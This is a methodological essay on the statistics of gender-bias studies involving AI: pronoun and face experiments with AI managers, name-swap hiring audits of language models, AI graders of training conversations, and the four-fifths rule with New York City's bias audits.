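According to the sensitivity analysis, the text experiment had 80% power to detect an effect of f = 0.121. Cohen's f is the spread of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups, and f² equals ηp² / (1 − ηp²). The figure matches a test for any difference among the 12 groups, which has 11 degrees of freedom. The gender test compares only three groups and has two degrees of freedom, so it is more sensitive than the published figure suggests. But tests on part of the sample are less sensitive.

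Only the first row of this table comes from the paper. The other rows are new calculations from the published degrees of freedom. The last column assumes equal group sizes and puts the manager of unspecified gender halfway between the other two.

| Test | People | Smallest f with 80% power | As partial eta-squared | As a gap between female and male managers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
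| Text: any difference among the 12 groups | 1,157 | 0.121 | .014 | n/a |
| Text: gender, everyone | 1,155 | 0.091 | .008 | 0.22 |
| Text: gender, players who lost | 777 | 0.112 | .012 | 0.27 |
| Text: gender, players who won | 378 | 0.160 | .025 | 0.39 |
| Faces: gender, everyone | 1,345 | 0.085 | .007 | 0.21 |

The text experiment could therefore reliably detect a moderate bias across all players, but not a small bias or a moderate bias that appeared only among winners.

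The text experiment also had a fair chance of missing an effect as small as the one on trust in the face experiment. If a pronoun changed trust as much as a face did (.006), it had about 65% power to detect the effect. For an effect as large as the one on perceived competence (.009), its power was about 85%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because significant effects tend to be overestimates. With the correction for chance described earlier, they fall to about 54% and 77%.

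If pronouns have either no effect or an effect as large as the one with faces, then by Bayes' rule, using the higher figures, the null result on trust raises the probability of no effect from 50% to about 73%. For competence, the probability rises to about 86%. This is moderate evidence that a pronoun has a smaller effect than a face, and much better evidence than most null gender results provide.

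The power also depends on how many players noticed the pronoun. If 70% noticed it, a true gap of 0.20 standard deviations among them would be 0.14 in the whole sample, and detecting it would take about twice as many players.

### Whether faces and text really differ

The main conclusion is about a difference between two experiments, but Han and colleagues did not test that difference. They compared a significant result with a nonsignificant one, the fallacy that Gelman and Stern described. The right test is for an interaction between gender and the type of presentation (face or pronoun) in the combined data. Even with 2,500 people, that test would have only about 40% power for trust and 57% for competence if the true effects equaled the estimates for faces and were zero for text.

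The contrast also looks less sharp in the results for players who won the award. The table shows the gender effect on each outcome, with p-values in brackets.

| Outcome | Text (378 winners) | Faces (437 winners) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .012 (.11) | .014 (.051) |
| Competence | .010 (.14) | .020 (.012) |
| Leadership | .005 (.42) | .008 (.19) |
| Trust | .006 (.33) | .021 (.011) |
| Teammate | .001 (.81) | .003 (.51) |
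| Willingness | .006 (.30) | .008 (.19) |

Chance alone would give an average of about .005 in each column, so most of the text results are unremarkable. But the effect on fairness is nearly the same size in both experiments, though Han and colleagues call it marginal with faces and nonsignificant with text. These numbers do not show direction, so the two effects might favour different genders.

The claim that faces matter mainly after good news is also weaker than it looks. In the face experiment, the paper's text reports that all p-values among losing players were above .22, but its table lists p = .0555 for the effect of gender on perceived competence in that group. That effect has a partial eta-squared of .006, the same as the trust effect presented in the paper as real. The interaction between gender and winning was not significant for any outcome.

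The paper also reports that, among winners, gender differences appeared only for highly competent faces. But for competence ratings, the interaction between gender and facial competence had an F of 0.002 (p = .998), so the gender differences were almost identical for both kinds of face.

The face experiment measured six outcomes. The effect on competence remains significant after every correction for multiple tests described earlier. The effect on trust (p = .016) is not significant after the Bonferroni or Holm correction and is only just significant after Benjamini–Hochberg.

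### Assigned and perceived gender

The two experiments also defined gender differently. The text experiment used the gender the researchers assigned at random, while the face experiment used the gender each player perceived. Players rated how feminine and how masculine the face looked, and Han and colleagues classed it by the higher rating, or as ambiguous if the two were equal.

The researchers analysed the results by perceived gender because players often disagreed about the same face. But this gives up the main advantage of a randomised experiment. Players rated the manager's femininity and masculinity after learning whether they had won, and just before they rated the manager's competence and trustworthiness. A player who liked the manager may have seen a more feminine face, and the gender effect would then partly reflect the effect of liking on perceived gender. An analysis by assigned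 gender would avoid this problem, and reporting both would show how much the choice matters.

The faces differed in more than gender. The separate raters, who had not played the game, scored the female face meant to look less competent at 5.74 for competence and 6.39 for warmth. The corresponding male face scored 4.28 and 4.73. They also gave this male face about twice the femininity score of the male face meant to look highly competent (5.16 against 2.69), so the faces' apparent gender varied with their apparent competence.

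The difference in perceived competence could come from a gender stereotype or from a blurrier or less friendly image. The experiment used one composite face for each combination of gender and competence, so the results cannot separate these explanations. Adding more players would not help, because separating them would take many different male and female faces.

### The earlier experiment with AI and human managers

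In an earlier study from the same research group, *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) concluded that players judged female managers, especially female AI managers, more negatively when the players did not win an award. The 556 US adults in the study played the same robber puzzle for the same £0.50 award. The manager was either human or AI, and male, female or of unspecified gender. Players rated the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and their own willingness to work with a similar manager.

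Their regressions compare every group with players who won an award from a male human manager. Women who lost under a female AI rated its fairness 3.5 points below that baseline (p = .0002), and women who lost under a male AI rated it 1.3 points below (p = .15). Neither number measures bias against female AI, because both also include the effects of losing and of having an AI manager instead of a human one.

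The relevant gap is the difference between the two, 2.1 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The corresponding gap among men who lost was 1.5 points. If the groups were about equal in size, with roughly 27 losing players each, these gaps are about 2.8 and 2.3 standard errors from zero and would be significant in a direct test, so the evidence for this part of the claim is stronger than the published comparison suggests.

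The paper also claims that winners preferred male managers, but this claim has less support. None of the ten fairness comparisons between winners and the baseline was significant, and men who won rated the female AI about half a point fairer than the male AI.

The gaps among losing players are large, about 0.76 standard deviations for women and 0.62 for men. With groups of 27, only gaps of about 0.54 or more can be significant, so these estimates are probably too high.

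The later text experiment had 777 losing players, and the F for gender was below 1 on every outcome. With three equal groups, an F that small means the observed gap between female and male managers was at most 0.12 standard deviations. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be up to about 0.29. This rules out a bias as large as the earlier estimates, at least when the only sign of gender is a pronoun. The samples of winners are smaller, and by the same calculation the true gap in their fairness ratings could be up to about half a standard deviation.

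The strength of the gender cue may explain part of the difference. Cui and Yasseri told players that the AI had learned only from groups of one gender, showed a picture of the manager, and displayed its type and gender again while players waited for the decision. These cues are much more noticeable than "she" in one sentence. The earlier finding could be a real reaction to a stronger cue, or it could be an overestimate.

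In the text experiment, Cui and Yasseri analysed women and men separately and found that, before the game, women rated female managers slightly higher and men rated male managers slightly higher. The later analyses of variance did not include the player's own gender, so these opposite preferences could also have hidden bias by cancelling out, like the hiring tool's opposite gaps for mechanics and nurses.

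### Ratings and money

Participants can treat a male and a female AI differently without showing it in their ratings. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Limerick in Ireland, in which 189 people did office tasks with AI assistants in virtual reality. The assistant appeared as an ordinary chatbot, a faceless desk robot, or a human-like colleague called Johan or Johanna, and all versions ran on the same language model. Participants divided real money between themselves and the assistant.

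Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, and both men and women paid her less. Participants also saw her as less human-like. But the study found "no significant differences in trust and credit", as quoted by Tilo (2026) in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, where credit means how much of the work people attributed to the assistant. If the Limerick researchers had asked only about trust and credit, they could have made the usual claim that they found no gender bias.

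The nonsignificant trust result may also reflect low statistical power. If each person worked with one assistant and the four assistants were used equally often, about 47 people would have worked with each. A comparison of two assistants would then have 80% power only for gaps of 0.58 standard deviations or more. If everyone worked with both Johan and Johanna, the test would be much more sensitive.

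The experiment had only one male and one female character, so the pay gap between them might come from the animation and not from gender. Participants gave more money to the human-like assistants than to the desk robot, so Johanna might have earned less because her avatar looked less lifelike. But people may also see a female character as less human-like because of her gender, in which case the bias would work through that perception. Testing several pairs of avatars, matched for realism by separate raters, would help to distinguish these explanations.

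Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and each gains most by refusing while the other cooperates. The 402 participants tended to exploit partners labelled female and distrust partners labelled male, and did so about as much with AI partners as with humans, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025).

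A player may refuse to cooperate in order to exploit a partner or because they distrust the partner. A study that compared only the overall rate of cooperation could therefore find little difference between male and female AI, even though people refused for different reasons. A label was enough to affect behaviour here, so the null result for pronouns in the manager experiment does not show that people ignore gender whenever they don't see a face.

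### Combining experiments

Results for robots are just as mixed. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a scoping review of experiments with humanoid robots, lists an experiment from 2020 in which people trusted male robots more than female ones, and another from the same year in which the robot's gender did not affect trust. In a 2018 experiment, people donated more money to a female robot. The review maps the research but does not combine the effect sizes.

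Counting the significant and nonsignificant results would not settle whether the robot's gender matters. If 20 experiments each had 30% power to detect the same real bias, about six would find it and 14 would not. Readers might then conclude that the bias appears only in some settings. The effect might in fact differ between settings, as the opposite directions for trust and donations suggest. A meta-analysis can distinguish these possibilities by pooling the estimated gaps and measuring whether they vary more than chance would produce.

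A meta-analysis can include nonsignificant gaps only if authors publish their size, direction and precision. For the whole text experiment, Han and colleagues summarise the gender results on all six outcomes as "all ps > .10", which is not enough to include them. Another researcher could calculate the six gaps from their public data.

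## Name-swap experiments on language models

In a name-swap experiment, researchers give a language model the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores. The two candidates therefore have identical qualifications. The method comes from the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Employers would notice many identical résumés, but a model scores each copy without access to the others, so researchers can repeat the swap thousands of times.

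### How pairing increases power

Each résumé gets a score under both names, so its quality cancels out of the difference, just as a rater's generosity does when the same person rates both versions of an assistant. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two scores for the same résumé, and n is the number of résumés, the standard error of the gender gap is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

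With ρ = 0, this is the formula for two separate groups. With ρ = .9, the same precision requires a tenth as many résumés. Detecting a bias of d = 0.1 with 80% power then requires about 160 résumés, each scored under both names, compared with 1,571 essays per group in the earlier table.

Many studies ask the model only for a yes or a no. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer then add nothing to the gap, so McNemar's test uses only the other pairs. If the model calls back only the man in b of n pairs and only the woman in c, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n when the gap is small.

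### Thirteen models and two null results

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 13 models this way. They invented candidates for about 6,000 entry-level US job adverts and told each model to act as an HR manager and say whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman with the same education and work history.

Of the 13 models, one (GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023) favoured men, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two had no significant gap. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured men.

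| Model | Callback rate | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Only the man called back | Only the woman called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) | 1,750 | 827 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) | 1,137 | 3,926 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) | 597 | 1,484 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) | 499 | 586 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) | 1,873 | 1,886 |
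| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) | 1,738 | 1,684 |

For Gemini-2.5-flash, the formula gives a standard error of √3,759 / 48,048, or 0.13 percentage points. If the study had used separate groups of men and women, the standard error would have been 0.32 points, and the same precision would have required about six times as many applications.

These two null results are informative. The test of Gemini-2.5-flash had 80% power to detect a gap of 0.36 points and would almost never have missed a gap of one point. Ten models favoured women, and the interval for Gemini-2.5-flash excludes gaps as large as those in nine of them. If applicants' underlying scores follow a normal distribution and bias shifts them all equally, the largest gap in either interval corresponds to a bias of only about 0.01 standard deviations.

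By contrast, Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and others that found no detectable race or gender bias in a few models. That study used real résumés that differed in education and experience, which Gao and colleagues argue made it hard to isolate the effect of a name.

Gemma-4-31B has a statistically significant gender gap and GPT-5.4-mini does not, but Gemma's gap might be as small as 0.03 points and GPT-5.4-mini's as large as 0.35. Neither gap would matter much to an employer, but Claude 3 Haiku's would, because about 22% of men and 28% of women got a callback, and the ratio of those rates is just below the four-fifths threshold.

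Each null result concerns the average gender gap for one version of a model. OpenAI's models went from favouring men to favouring women to showing no significant gap in under three years, so a null result for one version is poor evidence about the next. Gao and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, which an employer might leave on, and the models they tested called back far more applicants than most employers would.

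The last two columns of the table show a more important limit. Gemini-2.5-flash gave different answers to the man and the woman in 7.8% of pairs, and these differences almost exactly cancelled out. They may be arbitrary reactions to particular names, or the model may prefer men for some jobs and women for others. Gao and colleagues publish no gender gaps by occupation, so their table cannot show which explanation is right.

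### Repeated runs, résumés and names

A name-swap study can have thousands of scores and still have a small sample. Suppose researchers score each of 10 résumés 200 times with a man's name and 200 times with a woman's. They have 2,000 pairs of scores but only 10 résumés. Suppose scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, and the true gender gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across résumés. The average measured gap is 0.02 points.

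| What the analysis treats as independent | Standard error | 95% interval for the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs of scores | 0.02 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| 10 résumés | 0.16 | −0.34 to +0.38 |

Analyzing the 2,000 pairs as if they were independent shows only how the model treats these 10 résumés. An employer wants to know how it treats résumés in general, and there the data are consistent with a gap of more than a third of a point. Using the first analysis to draw conclusions about résumés in general is called pseudoreplication. Statisticians usually warn that it causes false positives, but it also makes a null result look far more precise than it is.

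Names are a sample too. If the gap varies across R résumés, K pairs of names and individual runs, the variance of the average gap is roughly

s²(résumés)/R + s²(names)/K + s²(runs)/(number of pairs of scores)

Extra runs shrink only the last term. A study with one man's name and one woman's name has K = 1, so however many résumés it uses, it cannot separate the effect of gender from the effects of other things the names suggest, such as age or social class.

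Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) designed a Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, with this problem in mind. They converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and presented each under 12 pairs of names. Every candidate had the surname Sato, so only the first name signalled gender. Five models scored each résumé for two jobs on a scale from 1 to 10.

The main analysis used a crossed random-effects model. It treats the résumés, language models and name pairs as samples from larger populations, and allows each résumé, language model and name pair its own general level of scores. The model is "crossed" because every résumé appears with every language model and every name pair. Women scored 0.162 points higher than men, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.203.

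The analysis lets some résumés or models get higher scores overall, which is better than counting every score as independent, but it assumes that the gender gap is the same for all of them. Across the five language models, the gap ranged from 0.07 standard deviations of the paired differences for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.38 for GPT-4o. A rough calculation that treats these models as a sample of all models gives an average gap of 0.25, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.42. The published interval for the pooled scores, 0.18 to 0.26, is less than a quarter as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion holds here, but an interval that is too narrow would be more misleading for a null result.

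Hoffstedde and colleagues ran each prompt once with the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, set to zero. This should make the output repeatable, but when they replaced the names with a placeholder, making the "male" and "female" prompts identical, 17% of the pairs still got different scores. Part of any difference between two names can therefore be noise even at zero temperature, and a few repeated runs help measure it.

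### Average gaps near zero

Opposite gaps can cancel in an average, as they did in the invented hiring tool for mechanics and nurses. The largest real example is *Automating inequality?*, a study published in *PNAS* in November 2026. In its registration, Elass's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), the researchers planned to have language models write and screen résumés. The models would be told that the job seeker was a woman, told that the job seeker was a man, or told nothing about gender. The researchers then generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations with six models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

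Across the whole sample, the average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but the models scored women lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. Commenting on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI in Toulouse, put the score gap at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

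He calls the differences small but notes that automatic screening could repeat them across thousands or millions of applications. He also recommends auditing each occupation separately, because an unfair system would pass an audit based on averages.

The near-zero average depends on which occupations the researchers included. An employer that hires only electricians and roofers would see the gender effects for those two occupations rather than the average across all 98.

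Other studies have found the same pattern. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several open-source models whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman for each of 332,044 real job adverts. Callback rates for women were lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in female-associated ones. Most of the models favoured men overall, so the opposite gaps did not fully cancel out. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) switched the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary teaching.

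Carrasco Farré thinks that gaps in opposite directions explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, but they probably explain only some of the disagreement. In the Japanese study, women scored higher in all four jobs, and their advantage was slightly larger for doctors than for nurses (0.22 against 0.17 standard deviations of the paired differences), which is not what occupational stereotypes would predict. Whether the gaps reverse seems to depend on the model and the set-up, so a researcher with a null average has to check for reversals.

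The wording of a job advert can matter as well as the job itself. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 adverts in "agentic" language (such as "competitive" and "decisive") and 20 in "communal" language (such as "collaborative" and "supportive"). Six small models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman with the same profile. The profile stated the candidate's gender rather than relying on a name to signal it.

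| Advert | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

An audit of only the agentic adverts would probably have reported no gender bias, while an audit of only the communal adverts would have found a preference for women. The average gap over all 40 adverts is about +0.15.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language lowers women's scores, because the difference between agentic and communal adverts was significant for women but not for men. This repeats the mistake of comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one. From the published effect sizes, the change in the gender gap would be a little over two standard errors from zero if all the scores were independent, but they are not, because six models scored the same adverts. Under agentic wording, the gap of −0.13 is less than one standard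 error from zero, so the study does not show that women did worse than men. It shows more clearly that women did better than men under communal wording.

The agentic adverts also had different job titles (such as regional director) from the communal ones (such as patient care coordinator). The difference for women remained when the models saw only the description (0.69 points) but was not significant when they saw only the title. The wording of the description therefore seems to matter more than the title.

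### Null results that depend on the prompt

A null result also applies only to the prompt tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether models show less gender bias when the prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They asked six open models to complete sentences about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely the models were to use "he", "she" or "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and in whether they gave an instruction or plain text for the model to continue.

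The score for comparing two prompts is half the sum of the absolute differences in each pronoun's share. A score of 0 means that the prompt made no difference, and 1 means that the answers changed completely. Most models averaged about 0.5. Prompts that mentioned gender or gave an instruction made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published bias benchmarks to make gender more prominent, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed direction.

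A model can look unbiased in an audit that resembles a bias test and behave differently in actual use. Gao and Kreiss think this can be explained by differences between text about gender bias and other text in the training data, which models reproduce. They do not claim that models know they are being tested.

Their experiments tested pronouns, though, not hiring. A typical name-swap prompt contains a name and a résumé and never mentions gender, so it looks less like a bias test. Telling a model to ignore gender does not reliably remove bias in hiring either. Carrasco Farré says that in the *PNAS* study, asking for neutrality had almost no effect, while asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

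Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender. It reduced the 0.162-point gender gap by 0.023 points, which was not significant (p = .31), and they concluded that it produced no meaningful reduction. But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed up to two-fifths of the gap or made it slightly worse, though it did not come close to removing the whole gap.

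Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five models, had no significant gender gap without the instruction to be fair (0.072, interval −0.010 to +0.153, p = .085) but a significant gap of 0.125 with it. Llama probably had a small preference for women both times, because the two estimates differ by only about 0.9 standard errors and the interval for the nonsignificant result included 0.125. Someone who looked only at whether each gap was significant would think that telling Llama to be fair had made it biased.

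The result also depends on what researchers ask the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave several older models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. They asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Most models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but offered them less money. A study that asked only one of these questions would have missed this conflict.

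Their bias measure relies on the misreading of p-values. They define bias as 1 − p, averaged over comparisons between genders, reasoning that an unbiased model would have a p-value of 1. But an unbiased model's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its bias score would average about 0.5. For a given gap, the score also rises with the sample size. The 0.6-point gap in the essay example would score 0.84 with 50 essays and 0.95 with 100.

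The formula can mislead in the other direction when researchers use it to compare prompts. Gerszberg and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if it lowered the bias score. A prompt that made the model's answers more erratic would raise the p-value and so lower the score, even if the average gap between men and women stayed the same.

### Changes that may not be about gender

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see gender bias where a model is only sensitive to wording. Swapping a name or pronoun edits the prompt, and any edit may change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence in the question.

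One proposal is to include a paraphrase baseline in every name-swap or gender-swap study. In the main version, another language model rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of the text as the gender swap did. For each prompt, researchers then measure how much the output changes after the gender swap and after the paraphrase, and test whether the gender swap changes it more on average.

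Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases with altered gender and writing style. Its creators had reported that these changes affected language models' treatment decisions more than human experts' decisions. With the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance would produce about six if each test used the .05 threshold. Yang and colleagues also reran Q-Pain, a study that had found racial disparities in models' recommendations for treating pain. Four of its five significant effects had a matching significant effect in the baseline.

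This is good evidence that the original studies overstated their findings, but it does not show that the models ignore gender. The difference between 14.9% and 14.1% is itself not statistically significant. If the two sets of changed answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points. The true interval is probably narrower, because the same borderline questions may change in both conditions, but it may still include a gender effect of a few points.

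Some of the 120 tests also had little power. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the model's final output, such as the share of answers that change, were much less sensitive than measures based on its probabilities. If a gender swap lowers the probability of "yes" from .95 to .85, the answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers misses the shift.

Counting changes also ignores their direction. Suppose that giving candidates women's names changes 15% of a model's hiring decisions, always from yes to no, and that paraphrasing also changes 15%, equally often in each direction. The two rates of change are the same, but the women's names lower the hiring rate by 15 percentage points, while paraphrasing leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a regression that estimates the direction of the effect. When the model had to guess people's occupations from short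 professional biographies, the regression detected clear gender bias. Its null results are more credible because it can find bias.

McNemar's test partly accounts for random changes in decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The baseline is more useful for interpreting the individual changes behind a null average. In the résumé study by Gao and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash changed its decision in 7.8% of pairs when the name changed gender and in 8.1% when it changed from white-sounding to Black-sounding. The rates for GPT-5.4-mini were 7.1% and 7.4%. These similar rates suggest that many of the changes are reactions to any new name. Swapping one man's name for another man's name from the same racial group would test this directly. If that changed the decision in far fewer than 7% of pairs, some of the changes behind the two models' null averages would be due to gender.

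## Comparisons of real men and women scored by AI

In a name-swap experiment, the two candidates are equally good because the researchers wrote them that way. When an AI scores real people, researchers can only record each person's gender, and the men and women in the sample may differ in skill, experience or their reasons for taking part. The gender gap in the scores then has two parts:

gap in AI scores = gap in merit + bias

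Merit here means everything that ought to affect the score. In the first section's essay example, women led by 0.6 on merit, but the AI grader's bias of −0.6 reduced the score gap to zero. A significant gap is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect merit alone.

Researchers therefore need a measure of merit that does not come from the AI, such as expert ratings or later job performance. However, experts may favour one gender. A noisy measure also accounts for only part of a real difference in merit, so a fair AI can look biased after researchers adjust for that measure.

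### GPT-4o as a grader of suicide-prevention training

In *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training*, Yuval Haber and four colleagues tested a GPT-4o system that runs a practice conversation and then grades it. GPT-4o first played Ido, a 29-year-old colleague in distress after a traumatic event. The trainee had to ask him about suicide, persuade him to seek help and refer him to someone. GPT-4o then took the role of a clinical psychologist and gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10. Three people with backgrounds in psychology also scored each of the 54 conversations, which came from one online seminar in June 2024.

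Thirty of the trainees were men, 20 were women, and the researchers could not identify the gender of the other four. An analysis of variance on the AI's scores across these three groups gave F(2, 51) = 2.744, p = .074. Haber and colleagues wrote that this result and a similar one for the human raters gave "no indication of systematic gender-based bias", and in their conclusion they describe the AI's assessments as unbiased.

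Partial eta-squared, by the formula given earlier, is 5.488 / 56.488 = .097, above Cohen's benchmark for a medium effect. Its 90% interval, from the noncentral F distribution, runs from 0 to about .22. Omega-squared, which corrects for chance, is .06. On these figures, the study looks underpowered and seems to have nearly detected a sizeable gender effect.

The group averages show that the effect has almost nothing to do with men and women.

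| Trainees | Number | Average AI score | Average human score | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 6.50 | 5.68 | +0.82 |
| Men | 30 | 6.38 | 4.84 | +1.54 |
| Gender unknown | 4 | 4.25 | 2.92 | +1.33 |

About 99% of the between-group variation in the AI's scores comes from the difference between the four unidentified people and everyone else. Haber and colleagues found that these four had shorter, less developed conversations, which probably explains their low scores. Women and men differ by only 0.12 points. A test of that gap alone, using the error variance implied by the published F, has an F of about 0.05 and a p-value of about .82.

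That p-value is also weak evidence of fairness. The published F implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points within groups on the ten-point scale, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap between women and men runs from about −0.9 to +1.2 points. With 20 women and 30 men, the study had about 40% power to detect a gap of 0.5 standard deviations, and it reached 80% power only for gaps of at least about 0.82 standard deviations, or 1.5 points.

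Unlike most studies of this kind, the study has an independent measure of merit, the scores given by human raters. They put women 0.84 points ahead of men, seven times the gap in the AI's scores. GPT-4o scored both groups higher than the human raters did, by 1.2 points on average according to the paper, but the difference was 0.72 points larger for men than for women. If the human raters were right, the AI's scores erased most of a real advantage for women.

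The evidence for such a bias is weak. Given the published correlation of .72 between the AI's scores and the average human scores, the 95% interval for the 0.72-point difference runs from about −0.2 to +1.6 (p ≈ .13). The AI's scores were less spread out than the human ones and matched them only loosely, which would shrink any real difference between groups. A grader that ignored gender but agreed with the raters to this extent would show, on average, a gap of about 0.5 points in favour of women. The raters may also have been too generous to women. The data are therefore consistent with both a fair AI and one that marks women down by a point or more relative to men.

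Haber and colleagues did not test this difference. They reported a nonsignificant interaction between gender and rater, F(4, 102) = 0.379, but its degrees of freedom show that it compares the three human raters with one another and leaves out the AI.

They call the study a proof of concept, based on a convenience sample from a single seminar, and ask for larger and more diverse samples and more raters. They also say the AI needs calibration before anyone uses it for high-stakes assessment. They say the small sample limits how far the findings generalise, but do not mention that it also limits the test's ability to detect a gender effect.

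### A similar gap with a different conclusion

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Platform Scores Miss*, handled a similar result better. At a medical university in Guangzhou, 22 students (7 men and 15 women) each talked to up to eight AI teaching agents, which played roles such as a patient or a senior doctor. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave each of the 167 conversations a score out of 100 for how well the agent had taught. The gender comparison was therefore about the quality of teaching that men and women received, not how well they performed.

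The average score was 79.1 for the men's conversations and 80.1 for the women's (p = .82, d = 0.07). The gap between women and men in GPT-4o's scores for the suicide-prevention trainees was also about d = 0.07. Zhang and colleagues called their comparison "substantially underpowered" and cautioned against taking the result as evidence that the agents taught men and women equally well. Their caution is justified because, if each student counts once, a study of this size has only about 18% power to detect a gap of d = 0.5.

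Their study also shows how a lenient AI grader can produce a null result. Three models scored the same conversations on eight qualities. Claude gave the maximum mark 17% of the time, DeepSeek V4 30% and Qwen 2.5 51%. On three of the qualities, Qwen gave full marks to more than 90% of conversations. When nearly everyone gets full marks, the averages for men and women must be almost equal, however differently the agents taught them. Readers should check whether the scores varied enough to show a gender difference before interpreting a null effect.

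### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

Companies that screen job applicants with AI usually report an impact ratio and seldom an analysis of variance. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

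The rule measures the size of a gap, but a significance test is needed to judge whether chance could explain it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and require both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant difference between the two rates. They test the difference with a z-test, which divides it by the standard error it would have if the true rates were equal. The invented cases in this table show how a gap can meet one criterion but not the other.

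| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | p-value | Adverse impact by both criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 men, 30 women | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | .11 | No |
| 300 men, 300 women | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | .0002 | Yes |
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | .046 | No |

In the first row, women are selected at little more than half the men's rate, but the employer passes because it had few applicants. Requiring significance reduces false alarms at small employers, where a few decisions can push the ratio below 0.80. It also lets a small employer with a large bias pass, so "no adverse impact found" has the same weakness as any other nonsignificant result.

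The ratio alone can also mislead, because it is only an estimate from a sample. An employer can pass at 0.82 when the true ratio is far lower, or fail at 0.78 by chance.

Neither criterion measures merit. Under US law, adverse impact can trigger an investigation, but it does not by itself make a selection procedure illegal. The federal approach is also in doubt because a 2025 executive order targeted the legal theory behind it. Bommasani and colleagues say the effect on employment policy is still unclear.

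### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to publish these ratios for automated tools that substantially help decide who gets hired or promoted. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

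The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

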